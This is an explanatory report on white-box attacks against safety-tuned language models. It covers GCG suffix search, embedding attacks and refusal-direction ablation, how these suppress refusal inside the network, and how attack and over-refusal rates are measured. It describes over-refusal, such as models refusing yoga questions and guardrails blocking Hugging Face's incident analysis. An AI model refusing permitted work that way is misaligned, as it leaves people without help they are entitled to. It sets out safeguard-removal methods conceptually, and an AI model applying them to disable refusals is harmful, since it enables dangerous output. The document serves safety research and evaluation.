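# White-Box Attacks on Safety-Tuned Language Models, and Whether Answering More Requests Weakens Resistance to Them

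## Refusal training, white-box access and two kinds of error

A safety-tuned language model has been trained to refuse harmful requests, after its initial training on large amounts of text. Most chat assistants are safety-tuned. The same numerical parameters produce the model's refusals and everything else it writes, so a person who has them can compute which changes to the input, or to the model's internal state, would make a refusal less likely. Researchers call this kind of search a white-box attack. Refusal training also makes the model refuse some harmless requests, and developers then retrain it to do so less often. Measurements are needed to determine whether that retraining makes white-box attacks easier.

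A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens x₁ to xₙ, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, written P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The software picks a next token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To compute the probabilities, the model first replaces each token with its embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. The intermediate results at each layer are called activations, and they vary with the input. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that the layers use to compute these results. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed.

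A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in a calculation. Each slope is how fast a score, such as the probability that the model begins its reply with a refusal, would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. An attacker can use the same calculus with the weights fixed, taking the gradient with respect to the embeddings or activations to find changes of input that would weaken the refusal. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the standard attack since its publication in 2023, uses gradients to choose extra tokens for the prompt.

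### How a model learns to refuse

The initial training on web text leaves a model able to continue harmful text as readily as any other. To change that, developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example replies. Some examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and others pair harmless requests with answers. The harmless examples matter because a model that saw only refusals could fit its data perfectly by refusing everything. Their wording also matters. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compared about 22,000 generic harmless examples with 248 that shared the vocabulary of the harmful set, and training on the 248 led to far fewer refusals of harmless requests.

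Reinforcement learning from human feedback works from comparisons. People see two replies to the same request and mark the better one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, gets rid of the reward model. As Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, set it out, each training example has three parts: a request x, a chosen reply y_c and a rejected reply y_r. For a harmful request the chosen reply can be a refusal and the rejected one a harmful answer. Training then minimises, on average over the examples,

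L = −log σ( β log [π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and π_ref is the probability from a fixed reference model. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the preferences count. The loss falls when the chosen reply gains more probability, relative to the reference, than the rejected one. The loss has no term for harm and pushes down whatever the developer labelled as worse, so the boundary between refusing and answering depends heavily on the examples.

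Good examples can be hard to find at this stage. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) drew its preference pairs from the outputs of the model being trained, an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Apertus. Most harmful prompts yielded no pair because the fine-tuned model never answered them.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often OLMo 3, a model family with public snapshots from several stages of training, gives unsafe answers at each stage. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. (A pretrained model rarely refuses, but much of what it writes is presumably useless as an answer.) In the branch that became the ordinary assistant, the rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose during DPO, then fell again during reinforcement learning to end at 3.9%. On a second benchmark,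 the rate was 35.4% at the start, 4.8% after fine-tuning and 9.8% at the end. The stages differ in data as well as method, so these numbers cannot isolate the cause of the later rise, but they show that later training can undo some of the safety gained in fine-tuning. *How I Aligned Your Model* likewise traces most of the safety to instruction tuning, the stage at which a model learns to follow requests, and reports that this stage also makes the model refuse more harmless prompts.

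In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train refusal into three models and found that the method, and not only the data, changed how the network computes a refusal. No method achieved all three of their goals, which were refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can still correct. The first goal matters for white-box attacks because an attacker with the weights can look for the fragile components.

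### Who can see inside a model

How an attacker can search depends on what the attacker can reach. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access into levels, which in simplified form look like this:

| Level of access | What the holder can use | Kinds of search it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (black-box) | Prompts and replies | Hand-written prompts, trial and error, prompts found on some other model |
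| Output probabilities (a form of grey-box) | Also the probabilities of possible next tokens | All of the above, plus searches that those probabilities guide |
| Full weights (white-box) | Also weights, activations and gradients | All of the above, plus gradient-guided searches, direct changes to embeddings or activations, and further training |

Definitions of grey-box access vary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) extends it to include some fine-tuning and a view of activations. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko count output probabilities as black-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical grey-box investigator is a company that has the logs of a model it deploys but not the weights. Definitions of white-box access differ less, since all of them give the holder what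 is needed to compute gradients.

By far the largest group with white-box access is people who download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4 and Google's Gemma 4 among the open-weight models, and OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini 3 among the closed ones, which users can reach only through the company's servers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the most advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot recall an open one or see what people do with it.

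Someone with the weights can train the refusals away instead of searching for inputs that bypass them. Zingg and colleagues describe this as cheap, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it among the reasons safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove. Resistance to white-box attacks on inputs and activations is therefore only part of an open model's security. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, for instance, explicitly exclude hostile fine-tuning from their threat model.

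Far fewer people have white-box access to a closed model. The developer has full access and can run any white-box test. A dishonest employee, or a thief who copies the weights, could have the same access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to guard against unauthorised release, access or theft, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

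Outside auditors usually do not get white-box access. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators are often limited to text, and that two of them had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU code asks for "appropriate" access without defining the term. The usual objection to giving more access is security, since gradients and activations can help someone reconstruct a model. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to address this, such as an interface that runs the auditor's computations on the developer's servers without releasing the weights, or a secure room on the developer's premises.

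### Why test a closed model with the weights in hand

Nearly everyone who attacks a closed model has only text to work with, so a white-box test might look like a test against an opponent who does not exist. The case for it starts from an asymmetry. An attack that succeeds proves a weakness, while an attack that fails proves only that one search came up empty. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, put this formally. For a model f and an input x, the quantity of interest is the worst case

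δ*(x) = max d( f(x), f(x′) ), taken over every altered input x′ that the rules allow,

where d measures how far the output has moved. Nobody can compute this maximum for a large model. Any actual attack gives a lower bound on it, and a stronger search gives a closer bound. Gradients generally make the search stronger, which is why white-box testing became the norm in earlier research on image classifiers.

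Secrecy is also an unreliable defence. Schwinn and colleagues invoke Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows its design. A defence that depends on keeping the weights private fails if they leak. Text-only and white-box attackers also differ less than they appear to. Casper and colleagues note that many text-only attacks are indirect white-box attacks, which either estimate gradients from large numbers of queries or find a prompt on an open model and reuse it on the closed one.

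Because text comes in discrete tokens, gradients are a much worse guide to swapping one token for another than to adjusting the brightness of a pixel. Schwinn and colleagues observe that automatic attacks on language models typically fall well short of complete success even when the model has no special defence, and that skilled people still do better. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack rather than a resistant model, which affects how to read almost every result on this subject. Embedding attacks avoid the problem by changing the numerical vectors directly, but they are less realistic, since a person typing into a closed chatbot cannot do that. Schwinn and colleagues regard white-box tests of this type mainly as a tool for developers.

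### Two errors and the rates that measure them

A safety-tuned model can go wrong by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the model gives a harmful answer when attacked. The response rate, which many papers call the compliance rate, is the share of harmless requests that the model answers. The over-refusal rate is one minus the response rate. All three rates depend on a judge, which is the rule, model or person that decides whether an output counts as a refusal or as harmful.

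Over-refusal is often only a nuisance, as when a model balks at a question about how to kill a Python program, but it can also hinder the response to a cyberattack. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a break-in at the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack by feeding the intruder's commands to leading closed models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The models included Claude Opus and Fable, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. "Guardrails" can mean trained refusals or separate filters around the model, so the episode illustrates the effects of the error more clearly than its cause.

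Neither rate means much alone. Suppose a tester gives some imaginary models 100 harmful requests, first plainly and then with a white-box attack, along with 100 harmless requests:

| Invented model | Harmful requests answered, no attack | Harmful requests answered under attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers everything | 100 | 100 | 100 |
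| Cautious model | 1 | 20 | 70 |
| Cautious model retrained, resistance kept | 1 | 20 | 95 |
| Cautious model retrained, resistance lost | 1 | 40 | 95 |

The model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of 0% and the worst possible response rate, also 0%. Anyone who looked only at attacks would call this useless model the safest in the table.

Real results show a milder version of this. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an attack that removes a single direction from the model's activations, and scored the harmfulness of its replies from 0 to 1. The model averaged 0.75 without a defence, 0.07 with an earlier defence called Deep Refusal, and 0.05 with their own method. But on harmless prompts with alarming wording, it refused 48% of the time with Deep Refusal and 1% with their method. This comparison somewhat favours their method, because its training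 data included 150 prompts from the same collection as the 100 test prompts. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, complain that few defence papers report both harmfulness under attack and refusals of harmless prompts, and argue that researchers should always measure them together.

To test whether answering more requests weakens resistance, researchers can train a model further to raise its response rate and run the same white-box attack before and after, with the same computing budget, harmful requests and judge. They can then calculate how many percentage points the attack success rate rises, if at all, for each point gained in response rate. In the last row of the invented table, the response rate rises by 25 points and the attack success rate by 20, or 0.8 points for each point gained. In the row above it, the response rate rises by the same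 amount but the attack success rate does not rise.

Measuring how much an attack's success rate has changed takes more data than one might expect. Beyer and colleagues give an example in which an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. Commonly used sets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. A rise from 20 to 25 successes in 100 could easily be chance, so a study that finds no significant change may have been too small to detect one.

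Checking that a model still refuses plain harmful requests does not measure how well it resists attack. A developer who has cut over-refusal will naturally run this kind of check, and the SORRY-Bench figures for OLMo 3 are an example. All three versions of the cautious model in the table pass it equally well, with one harmful answer in 100, but under attack one of them complies twice as often as the others.

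## How gradient attacks work and what they change inside the model

A gradient shows how to raise or lower a number, so an attacker must first turn "the model answers the harmful request" into a number. GCG, introduced by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, scores only the first few words of the reply. It searches for added text that makes the model likely to begin by agreeing and restating the request. The paper gives two reasons for not scoring the probability of a specific harmful answer instead. Any request has many possible answers, and the model may be far more likely to write one that the attacker did not think of. An answer written for one request also can't be reused to attack with another.

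Write x for the whole prompt, including the tokens that the attacker adds, and y₁ to y_H for the tokens of the agreeing opening. The probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. GCG minimises the negative logarithm of that product:

L(x) = −log P(y₁, …, y_H | x) = −[ log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1}) ]

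This quantity, the loss, is zero when the model is certain to open its reply this way, and it grows as that opening becomes less likely. The attacker changes only the added tokens, called a suffix, which GCG puts after the harmful request.

A few words of agreement matter because the model's own words become part of the text it continues. Once a response opens by promising an answer, an answer is more likely to follow than a refusal. Zou and colleagues found that models pushed into such an opening tended to continue directly with the harmful content.

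The opening is still only a proxy for what the attacker wants. Zou and colleagues point out that if the score covered just the first word, the search could settle on text that tells the model to ignore the request and tell a joke, so the model would agree but produce nothing harmful. Restating the request in the opening makes this less likely but does not rule it out. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) used GCG to find a single suffix for 25 requests. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, agreed to the requests but then wrote about Marvel characters or gave fitness tips. Their replies averaged 0.05 and 0.03 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The same procedure worked better on Llama-3.1-8B, whose replies averaged 0.28 on requests not used in the search.

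### Choosing tokens with a gradient

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an attacker has 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible ten-token suffixes. In most problems of this size, the searcher can take a small step in the direction given by the gradient, recompute the gradient and repeat. Here the attacker can only replace whole tokens, because no token lies a tenth of the way from "cat" to "table". Even trying every possible single-token replacement would take about 500,000 runs of the model for each change to the suffix.

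GCG uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist. It represents each token as a list with one entry per vocabulary item, holding a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. The model computes the embedding from this list, so the loss has a slope with respect to every entry, even though no real token corresponds to a list with fractions in it. If g_u is the slope for the token now in some place and g_v the slope for a possible replacement, then

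loss after the swap ≈ loss now + g_v − g_u

One gradient calculation estimates how swapping in each vocabulary token at each position would change the loss. GCG keeps the swaps with the lowest estimated loss, runs the model on a sample of them, and adopts the one with the lowest actual loss. It then computes a new gradient and repeats the process.

An invented example shows why GCG runs the model instead of relying on the estimates. Suppose the vocabulary is only "apple", "brick" and "cloud", and the attacker has two places to fill, both now holding "apple". The model has a 2% chance of opening with agreement, so the loss is 3.91, the negative natural logarithm of 0.02.

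| Swap | Loss estimated from the gradient | True loss | Chance of an agreeing opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.91 | 2% |
| First place to "brick" | 2.4 | 4.20 | 1.5% |
| First place to "cloud" | 3.0 | 2.53 | 8% |
| Second place to "brick" | 3.3 | 3.51 | 3% |
| Second place to "cloud" | 4.6 | not computed | not computed |

GCG drops the last swap because its estimate is poor, then runs the model on the other three to measure their true loss. The swap with the best estimate makes agreement less likely, because the slope only describes what happens close to "apple", and "brick" is far from it. Putting "cloud" in the first position has a worse estimate but the lowest true loss, so GCG keeps that swap and continues from there.

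The search can also miss the best suffix. Suppose "brick cloud" would raise the chance of agreement to 60%, but the current suffix is "cloud apple". The two differ in both places, so no single swap turns one into the other. The search will find "brick cloud" only if it first selects a pair with "brick" in the first place or "cloud" in the second.

The measured success rate of an attack can depend heavily on the search method. Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna, an open model, produce prescribed strings. Two earlier gradient methods never succeeded, a third succeeded 25% of the time, and GCG succeeded 88% of the time. Testing with only the first two methods would have made the same model look fully resistant.

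### Embedding attacks

*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirement that the added text consist of real tokens. Its attack has the same kind of objective as GCG, but it adds vectors directly to the embedded request and adjusts them by following the gradient in small steps. It doesn't need a shortlist of candidate tokens, because any small change to the vectors still gives a valid input.

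In the three-word example, someone typing a prompt can put only three different vectors in each place, the embeddings of "apple", "brick" and "cloud". An embedding attack can put any vector there, and almost all of them correspond to no word. Every typed suffix also remains available, since the attacker can simply enter the embeddings of its tokens. So for the same number of added places,

lowest loss over all vectors ≤ lowest loss over all tokens

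and the best embedding attack is at least as good as the best typed one. It is also easier to find. On four open models, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues got past refusal on almost every request, at a small fraction of the computing cost of a search over tokens.

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues set no limit on how far the added vectors may lie from real embeddings, so the model can receive input unlike anything it was trained on. Even if the attack succeeds, there may be no typed prompt with the same effect. But when a strong embedding attack fails, that is better evidence of resistance than a failed GCG run, because the search was less restricted and had a more reliable gradient.

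### GCG on newer models

GCG's first targets were models from 2023. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran it on three later models with 0.5, 1 and 20 billion parameters. They used coding requests written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They scored the replies with a simple rule that counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and they also had GPT-4o judge whether each reply was actually harmful.

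| Model | Requests | Success by the simple rule | Success according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Coding | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coding | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | AdvBench | – | 4.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Coding | – | 12.3% |

The simple rule, which checks only for missing refusals, raises the measured success rate on AdvBench by about 30 percentage points. A higher rate is expected because GCG searches for replies that open with agreement, which is nearly the same thing the rule measures. The rule would have counted the fitness tips as a success. It was useless for gpt-oss-20b, which rarely writes stock refusals in the reasoning that precedes its answer.

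Tan and colleagues conclude that coding requests are more vulnerable than ordinary harmful ones on all three models. Their results support this for Llama and gpt-oss. For Qwen, the difference is 3.5 points when GPT-4o judges the responses, about as large as the variation between repeated runs, and under the simple rule coding requests are slightly less vulnerable. Tan and colleagues suggest that models have more trouble recognising harmful intent in requests for code. That is plausible, but the two sets of requests come from different sources, and the coding requests may simply be milder.

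Three models are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences in the models and the limits of the search. GPT-4o's figure on AdvBench falls from 62.6% to 4.0% as the models get larger, and Tan and colleagues think this is because larger models present the search with a more complicated loss. But the models come from three families with different safety training, and the researchers kept the search small to save computing time. The largest model also writes out reasoning before it answers, which may make an attack on the opening of the reply less effective.

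Comparisons that hold more things constant give mixed results on whether larger models resist GCG better. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) quotes GCG results for the Llama 2 chat models from HarmBench, a standard test of attacks. GCG succeeded on 34.5% of requests at 7 billion parameters, 28.0% at 13 billion and 36.0% at 70 billion, so a tenfold increase in size did not lower GCG's success rate. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) did find a drop within the Gemma 2 family, from 59.5% at 2 billion parameters to 40.0% at 9 billion.

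Models of about the same size differ a great deal in how often GCG succeeds against them, so how a developer trained a model seems to matter at least as much as how big it is. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and reports that GCG succeeded on roughly 12% of requests against Llama-3.1, 29% against Qwen2.5 and 55% against Mistral, although Mistral answered 35% of harmful requests with no attack. Newer models are not reliably safer. The highest GCG success rate in Coalson and Hong's tests, 70%, was against Granite-4.1-8B, the most recent model they attacked, though they tried only 50 requests.

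The results also depend on the details of the attack. Qwen2.5-14B is one of the models that answered a shared suffix with fitness tips and Marvel characters. But when Coalson and Hong attacked it with the standard HarmBench version of GCG, which searches for a separate suffix for each request, it gave harmful answers to 46% of their requests.

### The refusal direction

These rates don't show what the added tokens do to the model, so researchers look at its activations. At each position in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer uses the list to compute an update, then adds that update to the list's values. A list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change across all d numbers.

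Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations over each set, at a given layer and a given position after the instruction. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

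Each combination of layer and position gives a candidate. They tested these on other prompts and chose the one that switched refusal on and off most effectively while changing the model's other behaviour least.

Two interventions use this direction. The first adds it to the activation x, moving a harmless prompt towards the place where harmful ones usually lie:

x′ = x + r

The second projects it out. With r̂ for r rescaled to length 1, the product r̂ · x measures how much of x lies along the direction, and the intervention subtracts exactly that much:

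x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

In two dimensions, for example, let x = (3, 4) and r = (2, 0), so that r̂ = (1, 0). Adding r to x gives (5, 4). Projecting r out of x gives (0, 4), which removes the component along r and leaves the other unchanged. Arditi and colleagues added r at a single layer, but they projected it out at every layer and position so that no later layer could write it back in.

They tried both interventions on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Projecting out the direction sharply reduced refusals and made unsafe answers common. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

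Removing the direction did little other damage. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9% before. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, consistently fell by a few points, perhaps because some of its questions come close to topics that models refuse. The ability to refuse is therefore largely separable from the model's other abilities, so an attacker who disables refusal this way still has a capable model. Anyone with the weights can make the change permanent.

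The effect varies widely between models. With the direction removed, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 84.3% of HarmBench requests, while Llama 2 with 70 billion did so for only 4.4%. Both ran with their default system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Llama 2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and evidently preserved many refusals, although further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that its wording is only part of the explanation.

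The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of adding or removing the direction. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in more than whether the model refuses them, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger".

### What typed attacks do to the refusal direction

The text of a prompt can have an effect similar to projecting the refusal direction out of the model's activations. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful instructions through a small Qwen model unchanged, with one adversarial suffix that worked on that model, and with random suffixes of the same length. At the last position of the prompt, just before the reply begins, activation along the refusal direction was high for both the unchanged instructions and those with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it dropped to about the level of harmless instructions.

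Arditi and colleagues also traced how an adversarial suffix suppresses the refusal direction. When a layer processes one position, it draws on earlier positions through attention, which is carried out by many separate units called heads. The researchers identified the eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the instruction, which contains the harmful content. When the suffix is added, much of their attention shifts to the suffix, and they contribute less to the refusal direction.

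One suffix on one small model is weak evidence, but later work supports the same conclusion. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) attributes the effectiveness of GCG suffixes to this kind of takeover, and finds it most extreme in suffixes that work on many requests. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a suffix works on more requests the further it pushes activations away from the refusal direction. Suffixes that cause larger changes at right angles to that direction also work on more requests, so a good suffix probably does more than suppress refusal.

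Coalson and Hong extended the measurement to other kinds of attack. They tested six attacks on 200 harmful requests. The attacks included GCG, handwritten prompts, and using a second language model to rephrase the requests more persuasively. All six substantially reduced average activation along the refusal direction, by as much as 83%. Some of these attacks use the model's weights and others use only text, and nobody designed them to work through the same mechanism.

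Coalson and Hong also projected the direction out of four models that had no special defence. The table compares the results with those for the same models without an attack and under GCG.

| Model | Harmful answers, no attack | Harmful answers under GCG | Harmful answers, refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0% | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.5% | 17.5% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0% | 59.5% | 91.0% |
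| Gemma-2-9B | 1.5% | 40.0% | 60.0% |

Llama-3-8B is the most resistant of the four to GCG and the least resistant to removing the direction. Its refusals depend on the same kind of component as the other models', but tokens that suppress it are harder to find with GCG. A model with a low GCG success rate can therefore still be vulnerable to a direct intervention, so it is worth testing with both.

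A further test by Coalson and Hong gives stronger, though not conclusive, evidence that the attacks succeed because of the drop in activation. They used a version of Gemma-2-9B with some extra refusal training. An attack that scrambles the wording of requests still got harmful answers to 82% of them, and it cut activation along the model's refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring the direction while the model was writing reduced the success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. This shows that restoring the missing component is enough to bring refusal back. But adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse almost anything, so the test does not rule out that the attack also changed other things.

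### Recognising harm and refusing

*HARC* (2026) tests whether a model still represents a request as harmful under typed attacks by estimating separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. While the model reads the prompt, a well-known role-play attack suppresses refusal but leaves harmfulness intact. PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, suppresses harmfulness but leaves refusal active. An attack that disguises the request as a programming task suppresses both.

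The finding about PAIR seems to contradict Coalson and Hong, who list PAIR among the six attacks that reduce activation along the refusal direction. The discrepancy probably comes from how they estimated that direction. They took the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, which mixes perceived harm with refusal, so activation along it can fall when either one falls. All six attacks could therefore suppress this direction without switching off the same mechanism.

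*HARC* also tracked the harmfulness and refusal signals after the model had begun to reply. Under the role-play attack and PAIR, both signals came back strongly while the model was writing the harmful answer, too late to stop it. This fits the reasoning behind GCG's objective, which is that a model tends to continue answering once it has started to comply.

Hu and colleagues studied where in the prompt refusal begins. They wrote 40 pairs of prompts that differed only in what made one of them harmful, copied activations from the harmful prompt into the model's run on the harmless one, and checked whether the model now refused. Copying worked well at the harmful word. Just after that word, it had little effect in the early layers and a very strong effect in the middle ones, which suggests that the refusal forms there. The effect was weaker at the end of the prompt, where most studies measure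 the refusal direction.

An attack suffix cannot change what the model has already computed on the request, because the activations at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it. The suffix can only stop later positions from using those earlier activations. Hu and colleagues trained a detector on the earlier activations, leaving known attacks out of its training data. It still flagged between 85% and 97% of GCG prompts on three models, at a setting where it also flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set of alarming-looking prompts. Because the detector learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, its success shows that information about harm survives the attack. It is less clear whether that information is already the beginning of a refusal.

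The same argument does not apply to attacks that rewrite the request or put text in front of it, because these change the model's computation from the start. It also does not apply to a request disguised so well that the model never detects that it is harmful. Hu and colleagues give encoded text as an example.

### Several directions and a single point of failure

The title of Arditi and colleagues' paper says that a single direction mediates refusal. Later work has found more. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for directions that control refusal, instead of subtracting averages. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of such directions. A cone here consists of all the combinations

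λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least zero,

where b₁ to b_N are directions at right angles to one another. The largest cones had five dimensions, although in the bigger cones more of the directions had only a weak effect.

Directions at right angles can still depend on each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues projected out one refusal direction, the activation along another often fell in later layers, because the layers in between mix the two. They therefore used a stricter test, counting two directions as independent only if removing either one left the activation along the other unchanged at every layer, and found several refusal directions that passed. They also used GCG to find suffixes that suppressed one of these independent directions, so typed prompts can affect the extra directions too.

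Models decline requests for many reasons. For example, a request may be dangerous or incomplete, or it may ask for something a text model cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a refusal direction for each of 11 categories on three models. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. On Gemma-2-9B, the similarity was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and it was close to 0 for some pairs.

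Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. As the researchers increased the strength, the model refused more harmful and more harmless requests, until it refused nearly everything. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, for example with a moral objection or a confused request for more information. Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation down into a small number of learned features. They found that the 11 directions are different mixtures of features that share a core set.

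Whether having more refusal directions protects a model better depends on how they work together. An attacker must suppress all of them if any one can produce a refusal alone, but only one if refusal needs them all. The cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found look more like the second case, since removing one direction from a cone can be enough to get harmful answers. There is some backup, though. On Gemma-2-2B, they got more harmful answers by removing several independent directions together than by removing one, with the gains levelling off after about four.

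Coalson and Hong also conclude from their removal results that any extra directions in their four undefended models did not keep refusal working for most requests once the main direction was gone. They call such models "fail-open", meaning that a partial failure leaves the model answering instead of refusing, and they then train models so that refusal survives the loss of a direction. The failure was incomplete even in the undefended models, since Gemma-2-9B still withheld harmful answers on 40% of requests after the main direction was removed.

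Results also depend on which direction a researcher removes. Joad and colleagues tested each of their directions on a varied pool of requests that the models had refused. On Llama-3-8B, removing a direction estimated from general safety refusals stopped only 14.1% of the refusals, while removing one estimated from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 69.5%. Removing the mixture direction stopped 81.1% and 87.1% on the other two models. The shared core seems to be what matters, and a direction estimated from a narrow set of prompts can miss much of it.

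Most attacks on undefended models therefore disable much the same part of the model, whether the attacker types the right text or edits the activations. One of Joad and colleagues' 11 directions, estimated from harmless prompts that only look dangerous, connects this part to over-refusal. Removing that direction also stopped 73.5% of correct refusals on Qwen-7B and 32.9% on Llama-3-8B, though only 4.0% on Gemma-2-9B. In at least some models, then, wrongly refusing harmless requests and rightly refusing harmful ones depend partly on the same mechanisms.

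## How resistance to white-box attacks is tested

To test how well a model resists white-box attacks, researchers collect harmful requests, attack the model on each one, record its replies, have a judge score them, and report the share of attacks that succeeded. Choices at these steps can change the result for the same model by tens of percentage points, making it look safer or weaker than it is.

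### The harmful requests

AdvBench, a set of 520 requests released with GCG in 2023, is still widely used. A language model wrote the requests, and some are poor test items. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) counted 24 that ask for essentially the same thing, instructions for making a bomb. A model that reliably refuses this one request gets credit 24 times. Other sets have different faults. One includes a question about whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists no symptoms, so no attack could produce a real answer. Another includes a question about marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places, and GPT-4 answers it without any attack. Unanswerable requests can make a model look safer than it is, and requests it would answer without an attack make it look weaker.

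Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers and built *HarmBench* to replace them with one. It has 510 requests, 110 of which include images. Developers can use 100 of the requests to develop attacks and defences, but the other 410 are for the final test and may not be used for tuning. HarmBench also has 100 requests that come with background material, so that a harmful answer would give an attacker more than a search engine could. One of the researchers searched Google for answers to 20 requests from each of several sets, and found them for half of those from AdvBench but none of those with background material.

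Another 100 HarmBench requests ask for copyrighted text. Schwinn and colleagues object that some developers never trained their models to withhold such text, so a high attack success rate on these requests may reflect a design choice instead of a failure to resist the attack.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is smaller, with 100 harmful requests, but it pairs each with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a request about running a fake charity is paired with a question about businesses that have misused donations. A model that refuses any request containing certain words will refuse both. Chao and colleagues admit that some of the harmless requests are borderline and that developers might disagree about them.

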